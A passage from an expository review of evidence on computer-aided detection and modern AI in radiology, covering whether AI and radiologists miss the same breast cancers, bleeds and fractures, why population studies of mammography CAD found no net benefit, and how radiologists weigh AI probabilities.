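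Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, found a similar divide among 119 Swiss interval cancers. The AI system gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 51% of the mammograms on which radiologists, looking again, could see something suspicious, and to 13% of the rest. They take the 13% as a sign that AI can sometimes detect what radiologists cannot. But the same proportion of women without breast cancer score that high, so the 13% could all be false alarms.

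A mark in the right place is better evidence that AI has detected a cancer than a high score for the whole mammogram. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier Norwegian review in which AI had correctly located 93 interval cancers. Four specialists could find no sign of cancer on 24 of those mammograms. Some images that look normal to experts therefore seem to contain usable information, but this seems to depend on the software and the type of image, since Moshina and colleagues reported a much lower figure.

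Training may also pass human errors on to the software. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, tested three products that look for bleeding in or around the brain on CT scans, all trained on scans that radiologists had annotated. If annotators miss a faint bleed, they label the scan normal, and the software learns to treat similar scans as normal too. Later scans or biopsies could correct some of these labels.

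Still, an aid's users may not make the same errors as the people who labeled its training data. In the Swedish hospital where Järlevi and colleagues worked, the radiologist on call, usually a trainee, missed 24 of 176 bleeds. Of those 24, a senior radiologist later caught 16, and the best of the three products caught 17. An aid trained on experts' labels may therefore catch many of a trainee's mistakes.

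Rare types of disease are a less convincing explanation. People and software both see few examples of them, so both might miss them. Lobular breast cancer, which often spreads through the breast without forming a clear lump, made up 15 of the 95 cancers in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. It accounted for 6 of the 15 cancers that at least one first reader missed, but only 2 of the 8 that AI missed, close to its share of all cancers.

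In *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) report results that count against the idea that AI and radiologists make the same errors. Of 23 lobular cancers in their Korean patients, AI found 16 on mammograms and radiologists found 9.

Rarity can also cause the software to make errors that people don't. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* concerns osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare disease that makes bones brittle. The AI disagreed with the majority of the radiologists 86 times, and the majority was right 76 times, perhaps because the radiologists knew about the disease from sources other than images. These counts don't include errors that the AI and the majority shared.

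### Do modern AI and readers miss the same cases?

One way to test for shared errors is to divide abnormalities into those readers found and those they missed, then compare the share of each group that the software finds. If the errors were independent, the shares would be equal.

The cleanest data come from Jung and colleagues, because they report all four combinations of hits and misses by AI and radiologists. Among 454 women who developed cancer in the second breast after treatment for cancer in the first, AI and radiologists both found 205 cancers on mammograms. AI alone found 66, radiologists alone found 38, and both missed 145. If the errors had been independent, both would have missed about 85.

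Screening studies usually rely on cancers found later. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on the mammograms of 115,973 British women. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* counted the cancers in the 10% of Norwegian examinations with the highest AI scores. The table compares these results with those for hip fractures, brain bleeds and the older CAD. For CAD, the last column counts healthy women with at least one false prompt.

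| Software and images | Found, of those readers found | Found, of those readers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD, British trial | 77–86% | 42% | 83% |
| AI, Korean mammograms | 84% | 31% | 6% |
| AI, British screening | 91% | 25% (interval cancers) | 6% |
| AI, Norwegian screening | 93% | 38% (interval cancers) | about 10% |
| AI, brain bleeds (best product) | 93% | 71% | 1% |
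| AI, hip fractures | 96% | 87% | 0.5% |

In every row, the software does worse on the cases that readers missed. The gap is small for hip fractures and large for breast cancer. The results for bleeds and fractures probably overstate the AI's performance, because a scan with a bleed that both radiologists and all three products missed would count as healthy, and a fracture that nobody diagnosed would not enter the study.

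The results for breast cancer may be too harsh, because some tumours were invisible or not yet there at the time of the mammogram. In the Korean data, invisible cancers could explain the whole overlap, but only if they made up about 133 of the 145 that both missed. That share is high but not absurd, since radiologists looking back at the Swiss interval cancers could see nothing suspicious in 82 of 119.

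In an American study that Technology Networks describes, AI correctly located 73 of 224 interval cancers on tomosynthesis images that radiologists had read as negative. Such detections could help, and they are often cited as proof that AI's errors differ from people's, but the AI still failed on two thirds of these cancers. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports a lower share in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, for whom AI located only 3 of 18.

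A high score does not always mean that the AI located the tumour. In the British screening study, the AI correctly marked the tumour in only 58% of the interval cancers it flagged, so it located about one in seven of all interval cancers.

Comparing AI with human readers on interval cancers is unfair to the readers, because a cancer becomes an interval cancer only if the readers, between them, decide not to recall the woman or fail to confirm it. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* reports that AI flagged 126 interval cancers in Danish screening, while first readers flagged 39. AI found fewer of the screen-detected cancers than first readers did, 1,166 compared with 1,252, but that comparison is biased in the readers' favour. Together, the two results still show that AI and readers make some different errors.

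### Has the overlap fallen?

No study here tested old CAD and modern AI on the same cancers, so any comparison is rough. The closest one uses interval cancers that experts could see when they looked back. In the British trial, all 20 interval cancers were visible in this way, and CAD prompted 9 of them (45%) but also put false prompts on 83% of healthy women. The AI system in the Swiss study gave high scores to 51% of such cancers and to 13% of women without cancer. Software that marks most mammograms will hit some missed cancers by chance, so the modern system's advantage is considerably larger than the gap between 45% and 51% suggests.

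Modern AI also misses fewer cancers overall, so there are fewer that it and a reader can both miss. Taib and colleagues compared a commercial system with 1,258 British readers on ten test sets containing 328 tumours. The AI failed to mark only 13. Readers missed 17% of all tumours on average, but human error rates were about 63% or more for half of the 13 that the AI failed to mark. This suggests the AI and a typical reader would both miss between 2 and 3 tumours in 100. If their errors were independent, they would both miss fewer than 1 in 100. In the British trial, CAD and the reader both missed 14 in 100.

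So joint misses seem to have become rarer mainly because the software is more accurate. The tumours it still misses tend to be ones that people find hard. However, the 13 are an extreme group, because the AI also marked 28 tumours but scored them too low to recommend recall. Some of those were easy for people, including a 17 mm distortion of the breast tissue that only 9% of readers missed.

Differences in the kinds of cancer missed also suggest that AI and people do not simply make the same errors. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* looked at 26 cancers on which the two disagreed. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers AI missed and 21 mm for those people missed. Size alone would not make the larger tumours hard to see, so lapses of attention, which software does not have, may explain some of the human misses.

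An aid's false alarms seem to overlap with people's errors less than its misses do. In the Korean study, AI wrongly flagged 28 healthy women, and radiologists had read 25 of those mammograms as negative. One of the brain-bleed products put 85 of its 110 false marks on a normal fold of membrane and the veins beside it. Järlevi and colleagues thought a radiologist could often dismiss these marks easily. Their calculations assume that radiologists would dismiss every false mark, which is optimistic given what happened with false alarms for aneurysms.

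The three brain-bleed products also show that the overlap between an aid's errors and people's depends on the product. The best product found 17 of the 24 bleeds that the on-call radiologist had missed. Another found only 3 of them, although it found 72% of the bleeds that the radiologist had found. A hospital that wants software to catch what radiologists miss, or wants to divide cases between people and software according to their strengths, would need to know how many of the radiologists' misses a product finds, and the product's overall sensitivity doesn't show that.

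## Why did population studies of computer-aided mammography find no net benefit?

After the British trial found no average effect, Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that prompts might still have an effect in routine use that an experiment could not detect. American clinics soon used CAD to screen millions of women, and researchers compared the results with those of women screened without it. The largest studies found about as many cancers with CAD as without it, and several found more unnecessary recalls. The most likely reason is that CAD marked few cancers that readers would have missed without it, and readers dismissed many of those prompts. CAD may also have led readers to miss other cancers, offsetting part of the small gain that remained. All of this research used software from before deep learning, so it does not measure how well present-day AI works.

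### How CAD spread in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998, but clinics were slow to adopt it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payment for CAD. By 2008, 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare patients were read with CAD. In AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*, the researcher Joshua Fenton attributed the rapid uptake partly to these payments and partly to radiologists' legitimate worry about missing cancers.

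By 2015 Medicare paid about $7 per examination for computer-aided detection (CAD), and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues estimated the total cost at over $400 million a year. Group Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) reports that an editorial published with the Lehman paper called on Medicare to stop covering CAD.

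Opinion on computer-aided detection (CAD) had been divided for years. In 2008, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues, in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, still expected CAD to become increasingly important if its designers dealt with some neglected problems. A 2023 review, *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, concludes that traditional CAD may bring little or no improvement.

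### The 2015 registry study

Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital screening examinations of 323,973 women from 2003 to 2009, using five regional registries that link mammograms to cancer records. The 271 radiologists read 495,818 of these examinations with CAD and 129,807 without it. The researchers counted a cancer as missed if the radiologist did not recall the woman and she was diagnosed within 12 months and before her next screen.

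| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 85.3% (83.6–86.9) | 87.3% (84.5–89.7) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 91.6% (91.0–92.2) | 91.4% (90.6–92.0) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| In-situ cancers found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Missed cancers per 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Only the difference in in-situ cancers was statistically significant. For sensitivity, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.81, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.10. From a starting sensitivity of 87.3%, that interval ranges from a loss of about seven percentage points to a gain of about one. The study therefore provides good evidence against a large benefit and much weaker evidence of harm. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the result, so inexperience with the software does not explain it.

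A separate analysis included the 135 radiologists who had read at least one mammogram from a woman with cancer. It compared the area under the part of the accuracy curve that covered their actual false-alarm rates. The area was 0.84 with CAD and 0.88 without it, meaning that reading was significantly more accurate without CAD.

The extra in-situ cancers are the best evidence that CAD had a real effect on detection. In these cancers, called ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), the abnormal cells have not spread beyond a milk duct. They often show up as specks of calcium, which CAD was good at marking. Finding DCIS may prevent some invasive cancers, but some cases would never have harmed the woman. A rise in DCIS diagnoses is therefore hard to count as a benefit without a fall in later or larger cancers.

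The registries had readings both with and without CAD for 107 radiologists. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it, and the odds of recalling a woman with cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, interval 0.29 to 0.97). Comparing radiologists with themselves removes fixed differences in skill, so this looks like strong evidence of harm, although Lehman and colleagues advise caution because it is a subgroup result.

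There are other reasons for caution. The median radiologist in this group used CAD for 93% of examinations, so unaided readings were the exception. Some came from different clinics, where the women may also have differed. At the cancer rate in the whole unaided group, the 45,990 unaided readings would include roughly 225 cancers, so the gap of six percentage points amounts to about 14 cancers. The comparison adjusted for age, race or ethnicity and time since the last mammogram, but not for the year of the examination.

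### Other population studies

Gur and colleagues published a smaller comparison in 2004. It covered 115,571 mammograms that 24 radiologists at one academic practice read before and after CAD was introduced. Neither the recall rate nor the cancer detection rate changed significantly. The seven busiest radiologists found slightly fewer cancers with CAD (3.49 per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 3.61 without it), so the others presumably found slightly more. This resembles the pattern by reader skill in the British trial, but the difference could easily be chance, and the number of mammograms a radiologist reads is an imperfect measure of skill.

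In 2007, Fenton and colleagues reported data on 43 facilities in three states, seven of which had adopted CAD. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase was not statistically significant because only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with CAD. If that gain was real, CAD led to about 157 additional recalls and 15 additional biopsies for each additional cancer detected.

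A larger 2011 study by Fenton's group covered 1.6 million film mammograms at 90 facilities, 25 of which adopted CAD. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* reports that CAD was associated with significantly lower specificity (adjusted odds ratio 0.87) and no significant change in sensitivity (1.06). For invasive cancers alone, the odds ratio for sensitivity was 0.96. NEJM Clinician reports that 1,013 of the 7,722 women with cancer had been screened with CAD.

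| Study | Recalls per 100, without CAD | Recalls per 100, with CAD | Cancers found per 1,000, without CAD | Cancers found per 1,000, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gur, 2004 | 11.39 | 11.40 | 3.49 | 3.55 |
| Fenton, 2007 (seven facilities) | 10.1 | 13.2 | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Fenton, 2011 (facilities that adopted CAD) | 8.4 | 8.9 | Odds ratio 1.01, all facilities | Odds ratio 1.01, all facilities |
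| Lehman and colleagues, 2015 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In the same period, *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) pooled ten studies that compared a single reader with and without CAD. The estimated odds ratio was between 0.96 and 1.13 for finding cancer, which allows for a modest benefit, and between 1.09 and 1.12 for recall. With a second human reader and arbitration, the interval for finding cancer was similar, at 1.02 to 1.15, but recalls fell instead of rising.

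The CADET II trial, reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), seems at first to contradict this. It randomly assigned 31,057 women in England to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, and most received both. Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers with a recall rate of 3.4%, while single reading with CAD found 198 with a recall rate of 3.9%. The investigators concluded that single reading with CAD could be an alternative to double reading.

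But CADET II had no group with one unaided reader, so it could not measure what CAD added. One reader with CAD may have matched two readers because CAD helped, or because the second reader added little. The two methods also probably found partly different cancers, although their totals were equal. If the 227 were all the cancers that either method found, as the sums suggest, 170 of them were found by both methods, and each method found nearly 30 that the other missed.

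### Why some studies found more cancers

In a sequential study of 12,860 women, Freer and Ulissey reported in 2001 that CAD raised the number of cancers found by 19.5%, while recalls rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. In a sequential study, a radiologist records a decision without CAD, then looks at the prompts and records another. *Screening mammograms*, by Morton, Whaley and colleagues, used the same design for 21,349 mammograms.

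Sequential reading compares the same radiologist's readings of the same image, without and then with CAD, so differences between clinics cannot distort the result, but it has its own bias. If radiologists follow the intended routine, prompts can add a recall but cannot remove one, so the number of cancers found cannot fall. Radiologists who know that CAD is coming may also read less carefully the first time. If they overlook a cancer for that reason, it counts as a success for CAD if the software marks it, and as a miss in both readings if it does not, so the study records no harm.

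Carelessness could explain the whole 19.5% gain only if radiologists overlooked about one in six of the cancers they normally find. The gain could also be due to chance. With about 4 detectable cancers per 1,000 women, the study would have had around 50 cancers, so the gain probably came from only about eight women.

Cupples and colleagues (2005) and Gromet (2008) also found more cancers with CAD, but they compared their results with those from an earlier period, when staff, equipment and patients may have been different. A more sensitive method also finds a backlog of cancers when it is first introduced, so part of an early rise may not last. Gromet found that sensitivity was nine percentage points higher with CAD than for a single reader without it. If that reader was the first of a pair, knowing that a colleague would read the same images may have lowered the reader's baseline sensitivity.

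Levman (2013) makes the opposite complaint in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, arguing that registry studies underestimate CAD. These studies count a cancer as missed only if it comes to light before the next screen or within a year. Levman imagines a centre that finds 800 cancers a year and misses 200 that surface within that period, for a sensitivity of 80%. CAD then finds 100 more that would otherwise have gone undetected until a later screening round. Sensitivity becomes 900 ÷ 1,100, or 81.8%. The centre finds 12.5% more cancers, but its measured sensitivity rises by less than two points. If those 100 had counted as missed before CAD, sensitivity would have started at 72.7%.

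This is a flaw in the measure, and it probably affected the results for DCIS. DCIS seldom causes symptoms, so a missed case rarely surfaces within a year. Lehman and colleagues found more DCIS with CAD, but the measured sensitivity for DCIS was no higher, at 93.2% with CAD and 94.3% without.

The argument is less successful as a defence of CAD. In Levman's example, the number of cancers found rises by an eighth, but in the population studies it hardly changed. Levman replies that such a rise may last only for the first round of screening with CAD, after which fewer cancers remain to be found. But Fenton's seven facilities had used CAD for only 18 months on average, so their data should have included much of that early rise, although with 131 cancers found after CAD was introduced, they could have missed it by chance. If CAD instead continued to find cancers earlier after the first round,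 fewer should have appeared between screens, and the invasive ones should have been smaller. Lehman and colleagues found no drop in missed cancers, and Fenton's 2011 study found no significant difference in stage or size.

### False prompts and dismissed prompts

Lehman and colleagues give a simple calculation of the burden on readers. On the most optimistic view, CAD raises sensitivity by 20%, which means one extra cancer per 1,000 women. The software places two to four false prompts on each examination, so

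false prompts per extra cancer = false prompts per woman ÷ extra cancers per woman

which gives 2,000 to 4,000. If the true gain is smaller, the number is higher.

An aid can produce many false prompts and still be useful. Cancer is rare in screening, so even a good aid will produce many false alarms for each extra cancer it helps find. Its usefulness depends on how readers respond to the prompts. At Fenton's seven facilities, recalls rose by 31 per 1,000 mammograms. If each mammogram had about three false prompts, readers would have produced that rise by acting on only one prompt in a hundred.

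The radiologists in the 2015 study did not recall more women with CAD, so they must have dismissed nearly all the false prompts, which fits the idea that clinics got used to them. But a radiologist who dismisses thousands of false prompts will probably dismiss some correct ones too. In the Chicago experiment, radiologists dismissed 70% of the correct prompts. False prompts can therefore explain the extra recalls in the early studies and, less directly, why correct prompts helped so little.

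### How many cancers could CAD have added?

Early laboratory studies reported that CAD marked a high proportion of cancers. Most of those marks would not have helped in a clinic, because the radiologist would have found the cancer anyway. CAD can increase the number of cancers detected only by marking those the radiologist would otherwise miss.

In the 2015 study, radiologists working without CAD missed 0.62 cancers per 1,000 examinations. In the British trial, CAD correctly prompted 42% of the cancers that unaided readers missed. At that rate, CAD would correctly prompt roughly 0.26 otherwise missed cancers per 1,000 examinations. If radiologists acted on every such prompt, they would find about 6% more cancers. If they rejected 70%, they would find about 2% more, or one extra cancer per 13,000 examinations. At three false prompts per examination, they would see nearly 40,000 false prompts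 for each extra cancer.

These figures combine different software, readers and countries, and they leave out the cancers in Levman's study that would have stayed hidden until a later round. Even so, they show how much smaller the possible benefit is when we count changed decisions instead of marked cancers. An increase of 2% would be very hard to detect in the population data, because Lehman and colleagues' confidence interval for the number of cancers found ran from 16% lower odds with CAD to 15% higher.

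### A lower threshold for recall

CAD may also have lowered readers' threshold for recalling any woman, which by itself would find more cancers. At Fenton's seven facilities, the share of healthy women recalled rose from 9.8% to 12.8%. Under the bell-curve model from the 2004 experiment, a threshold change that produced this rise would also have raised sensitivity from 80.4% to about 84.4%. Sensitivity actually rose to 84.0%, so a lower threshold is enough to explain the gain.

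*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a similar result. Nineteen radiologists read 120 screening mammograms, 31 of them from women who later had interval cancers. With CAD, 17 of the 19 found more cancers, but all 19 also recalled more women overall. The recall rate rose from 32.2% to 42.1% for women with cancer and from about 17% to 24% for the others. The model predicts a rate of 41.6% for the women with cancer from the change in threshold alone. The match is probably a little too good, since the model makes convenient assumptions about how suspicion varies, but the change in threshold can clearly explain the gain without any improvement in skill.

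The same explanation doesn't fit two other studies. Freer and Ulissey saw a small rise in recalls, which would be expected to yield only 2% or 3% more cancers, but they found 19.5% more. In the 2015 study, radiologists recalled about the same share of healthy women with and without CAD, so their recall threshold seems not to have changed.

### Could gains and losses have cancelled?

Suppose the British trial's estimates are right, with a gain of 1.6 percentage points for less discriminating readers on easier cancers, a loss of 14.5 points for highly discriminating readers on harder ones, and no other change. If h is the share of cancers that are harder and r is the share of readings by highly discriminating readers, then

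change in sensitivity = 1.6 × (1 − h) × (1 − r) − 14.5 × h × r

Ordinary screening probably has a smaller share of harder cancers than the trial did. Without CAD, the trial's readers recalled about 90% of the easier cancers and 31% of the harder ones. At those rates, readers would match the 87.3% sensitivity of the unaided radiologists in the 2015 study only if about 5% of cancers were harder. Strigini and colleagues used 10% in their invented example. The middle column below keeps the trial's mix of readers, 12% of them highly discriminating.

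| Share of harder cancers | Change in sensitivity | Share of highly discriminating readers needed for zero change |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (the trial) | +0.6 points | 25% |
| 10% | +1.1 points | 50% |
| 5% | +1.3 points | 68% |

With these estimates, the gain and the loss cancelling would not by itself produce a null result in ordinary screening, because at least half the readings would have to come from people as discriminating as the top six in the trial. But the estimates are uncertain. If the true gain was at the bottom of its published interval and the true loss at the top of its interval, the two would almost exactly cancel for the trial's readers if 10% of the cancers were the harder ones.

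The benefits and harms also need not cancel exactly for a study to find no net benefit. With about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, a 1.1-point gain in sensitivity means detecting roughly one extra cancer per 19,000 women. Lehman and colleagues could not have distinguished that from no effect.

Sorting cancers by whether CAD prompted them gives a less favourable answer. If 10% of cancers are harder ones, CAD at its trial success rates would correctly prompt about 76% of all cancers. Applying the changes that Taplin and colleagues measured for marked and unmarked cancers then gives a net loss of about 1.4 points, close to the two-point difference in the 2015 study. The match may be a coincidence, because Taplin and colleagues used a test set much harder than ordinary screening. Even so, the estimated loss means that the experimental evidence cannot settle whether CAD's net effect was a benefit or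 a harm, only that it was probably small.

### Differences between clinics, and no measure of difficulty

Clinics that buy CAD may differ from those that do not. In the 2015 study, 34% of the examinations without CAD were of Asian or Pacific Islander women, compared with 7% of those with CAD. This suggests that many of the examinations without CAD came from a few places. The researchers adjusted for registry, age, race or ethnicity, year and time since the last mammogram, but could not adjust for the radiologists' experience. They also say that radiologists may have used CAD more often for difficult mammograms, which would make CAD look worse than it was.

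Fenton's 2007 study is partly protected from confounding because it followed the same seven facilities before and after they adopted CAD. Their specificity was higher than that of the 36 facilities that never used CAD, then fell below it after adoption, though their patients and radiologists changed little. A return to average performance would not explain a fall below the other facilities. Overall accuracy, measured as the area under the curve, was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it. That comparison is less convincing because it includes the 36 other facilities, where the women were older and had denser breasts, and the statistical adjustment may not have removed all the differences.

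None of the registries measured case difficulty, and the nearest substitute was breast density. Lehman and colleagues found no overall pattern by density. In the densest breasts, sensitivity was 72.1% with CAD and 77.8% without it, but the unaided group had only 26 cancers in such breasts. Density was also missing from the records of 40% of the unaided examinations. Density is also an imperfect substitute for difficulty, because a cancer in a dense breast can be obvious and most readers can miss one in a fatty breast.

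A separate panel could have reread the study's 3,159 cancers without CAD to estimate how hard each one was. The researchers could then have compared the original decisions with and without CAD at each level of difficulty. But only 639 of those cancers were in the unaided group, so if 5% to 10% were hard, the comparison for hard cancers would have included only 30 to 65 unaided women.

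## Do present-day AI aids still help on some images and harm on others?

With present-day AI, clinicians have still tended to improve on images that the AI gets right and to do worse on those it gets wrong. Unlike CAD, some present-day systems are right about most of the images that clinicians find hard, so the largest gains can come on those images.

Few studies directly test whether AI aids help on some images and harm on others. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 studies in which clinicians read scans with and without AI. They pooled 23 of these and found that sensitivity rose from 67% to 79% with AI, and specificity from 82% to 87%. They compared results by type of scan and level of experience, but not by case difficulty, so the averages could hide lower accuracy on some images.

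### When the AI is right, wrong or unsure

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 227 radiologists estimated the probability of each of several findings on chest X-rays. They saw the X-ray alone, or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference answers. The AI dates from 2019, so it is considerably older than the best systems now in use.

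The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their own probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's, but on average came no closer to the specialists' answers. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

Yu and colleagues used data from 140 of these radiologists to examine how results varied around the average. They sorted the AI's predictions by their distance from the specialists' average probability, then measured how much the radiologists' error changed. The distance and the change in error are both in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

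| Error in the AI's probability | Change in radiologists' accuracy with AI |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | +0.7 points |
| 20 to 40 | −1.5 |
| 40 to 60 | −3.6 |
| 60 to 80 | −6.6 |
| Over 80 | −16.8 |

The last row covers only 371 assessments, and its interval runs from a loss of 9 points to 24. The first row covers 176,130, about 82% of the total implied by the study design. The average gain over all assessments was less than 0.1 points, so losses averaging roughly 2.6 points on the other 18% must have almost cancelled the small gains in the first row.

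The pattern held for eight of the 15 findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, but was reversed for bacterial pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). Yu and colleagues saw no clear trend when they measured accuracy by the area under the curve instead.

The direction of the AI's error also mattered. Radiologists lost 2.9 points of accuracy when the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too high, but gained 2.7 when it was too low by the same amount. This could happen if radiologists working alone often overstate the probability of disease, so that even a prediction that is too low moves their estimates closer to the truth. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mental process from these figures, because several things vary along with the AI's error.

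Case difficulty and AI error probably go together, because an AI prediction is more likely to be far from the specialists' average when the X-ray is ambiguous. Yu and colleagues split the effect by the AI's correctness, not by how many unaided radiologists misread each X-ray, so their results cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of AI error.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of AI at different levels of the probability it assigned to a finding, which a radiologist can see before the correct answer is known. AI improved accuracy when that probability was below 20%. Radiologists made worse decisions with AI than without it when the probability was in the middle of the range, where the AI was unsure.

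When cases were split instead by the probability the radiologist gave without AI, AI seemed to help radiologists who were uncertain and to harm those who were confident that a finding was absent. This evidence is weaker because the same unaided reading is used both to sort the cases and as the baseline, so regression to the mean could produce some of the pattern. The split by the AI's probability does not have this problem.

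### How an unsure prediction can mislead

Extra information should not make a radiologist worse on average if the radiologist combines it correctly with what they already know. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for errors in how radiologists combined the two, using this model:

log odds with AI = b × evidence from AI + d × log odds without AI

The evidence from AI is the logarithm of how many times as often the AI gives such a prediction when the finding is present as when it is absent. An ideal radiologist has b and d equal to 1 and counts only the evidence the AI adds to their own.

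In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists made two errors. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated it as independent of what they had seen. The first error alone only wastes information, because the radiologist adjusts in the right direction but not far enough. The second can make a decision worse, because the prediction and the radiologist's opinion are based on the same X-ray, so the radiologist counts some of the evidence twice.

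An AI prediction that sounds unsure can still cause a false alarm. In an invented example, a finding is present in 10% of patients and the AI gives a probability of 50%, which raises the odds ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. The radiologist has already noticed a faint shadow and put the probability at 5%. If the AI is reacting to the same shadow, its prediction adds little, and perhaps the radiologist should go up to 7%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent, but gives it only half the weight independent evidence would deserve, multiplies the odds by three and ends up at 14%, which is too high even though the radiologist underweighted the AI.

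*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a separate experiment in which people also gave AI recommendations too little weight. Its reanalysis of the radiologists' data found suggestive evidence of similar behaviour. Underweighting alone would not explain harm, so the double counting matters more for patients.

### Which radiologists gained

Yu and colleagues found that the effect of AI varied between radiologists, with individual average effects ranging from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI tools before were all poor predictors of the effect.

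Martin analysed all 227 radiologists and scored each probability as a yes-or-no answer. Average accuracy rose from 90.09% without AI to 90.61% with it, so AI removed about one error in 19. Accuracy without AI was already high, partly because many of the 15 findings are uncommon, so "absent" is usually correct. On the two broader findings that Agarwal and colleagues focused on, radiologists' decisions about treatment or follow-up matched the reference only 73% of the time.

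Martin then considered ability, meaning a radiologist's accuracy without AI, together with calibration, meaning how closely the radiologist's average confidence matches that accuracy. For example, a radiologist who is right 90% of the time and 90% sure on average is well calibrated. Among equally calibrated radiologists, the more accurate ones gained less from AI. Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 percentage points more than others with the same accuracy.

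Ability on its own was a weaker predictor and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), probably because accurate radiologists also tended to be well calibrated. The published coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.7 between the two traits. Ability and calibration have opposite associations with the gain, so leaving one out hides part of the other's association.

Radiologists who know how often they are wrong may be better at judging when to defer to the AI. But Martin's results are associations, and the one for calibration lost statistical significance when he compared confidence with accuracy in ten separate bands, or when he used only the largest of the experiment's three designs.

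Martin's result for reader ability resembles the British CAD trial's result for skilled readers. The model predicts that a radiologist of average calibration whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average would lose about 0.2 points with AI, which is close to zero. Accurate readers also have fewer errors for an aid to correct. Martin split the effect only by reader, so a radiologist with no average change could still have gained on some X-rays and lost on others.

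### Agreement in routine use

Experiments cannot show how clinicians treat an aid after using it for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American health system that was introducing AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The study linked 117,063 scans to the radiologists' reports. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert.

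Radiologists agreed with the AI on 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it did not. They rejected 30% of its positive results in the first year and 12% in the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say this could mean that radiologists learned when the AI was right, or that they increasingly deferred to it. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive results and others almost none.

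These figures describe agreement and do not yet show whether AI made diagnoses better or worse. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate causal effects using the staggered introduction of the software and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists.

They interpret the gap between 84% agreement with positive results and 97% agreement with negative ones as a sign that radiologists accept negative results more readily. Most of the gap could arise because the software's negative results are more often correct. They cite earlier research in which similar software had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%. If 15% of scans show a clot, a radiologist who read every scan correctly without seeing such software's output would agree with 98% of its negative results and only 53% of its positive ones. The 97% agreement is therefore weak evidence about trust. The 84% could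 mean that this product raises fewer false alarms than the average one, or that radiologists accepted some false alarms.

Repeat scans also leave it unclear whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had AI output, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan and the AI had not detected it, radiologist and AI both found no clot on 54% of the repeat scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot before the repeat scan.

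### Strokes selected for being hard to see

*Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* deliberately included hard cases, which it defined by the stroke's size, location and timing. A stroke in the territory of the arteries at the back of the brain counted as challenging if the damaged area was smaller than 0.5 ml. A stroke at the front counted if the damaged area was smaller than 1 ml and the scan was done within three hours of the first symptoms. This definition does not depend on readers' errors, so the same decisions are not used both to define difficulty and to measure the aid's effect.

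The test set contained 130 challenging strokes, 40 that were more visible, and 80 patients without a visible stroke. Five readers, four of them trainees, judged every scan with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. With AI, their pooled sensitivity rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, while specificity fell from 88.8% to 84.0%.

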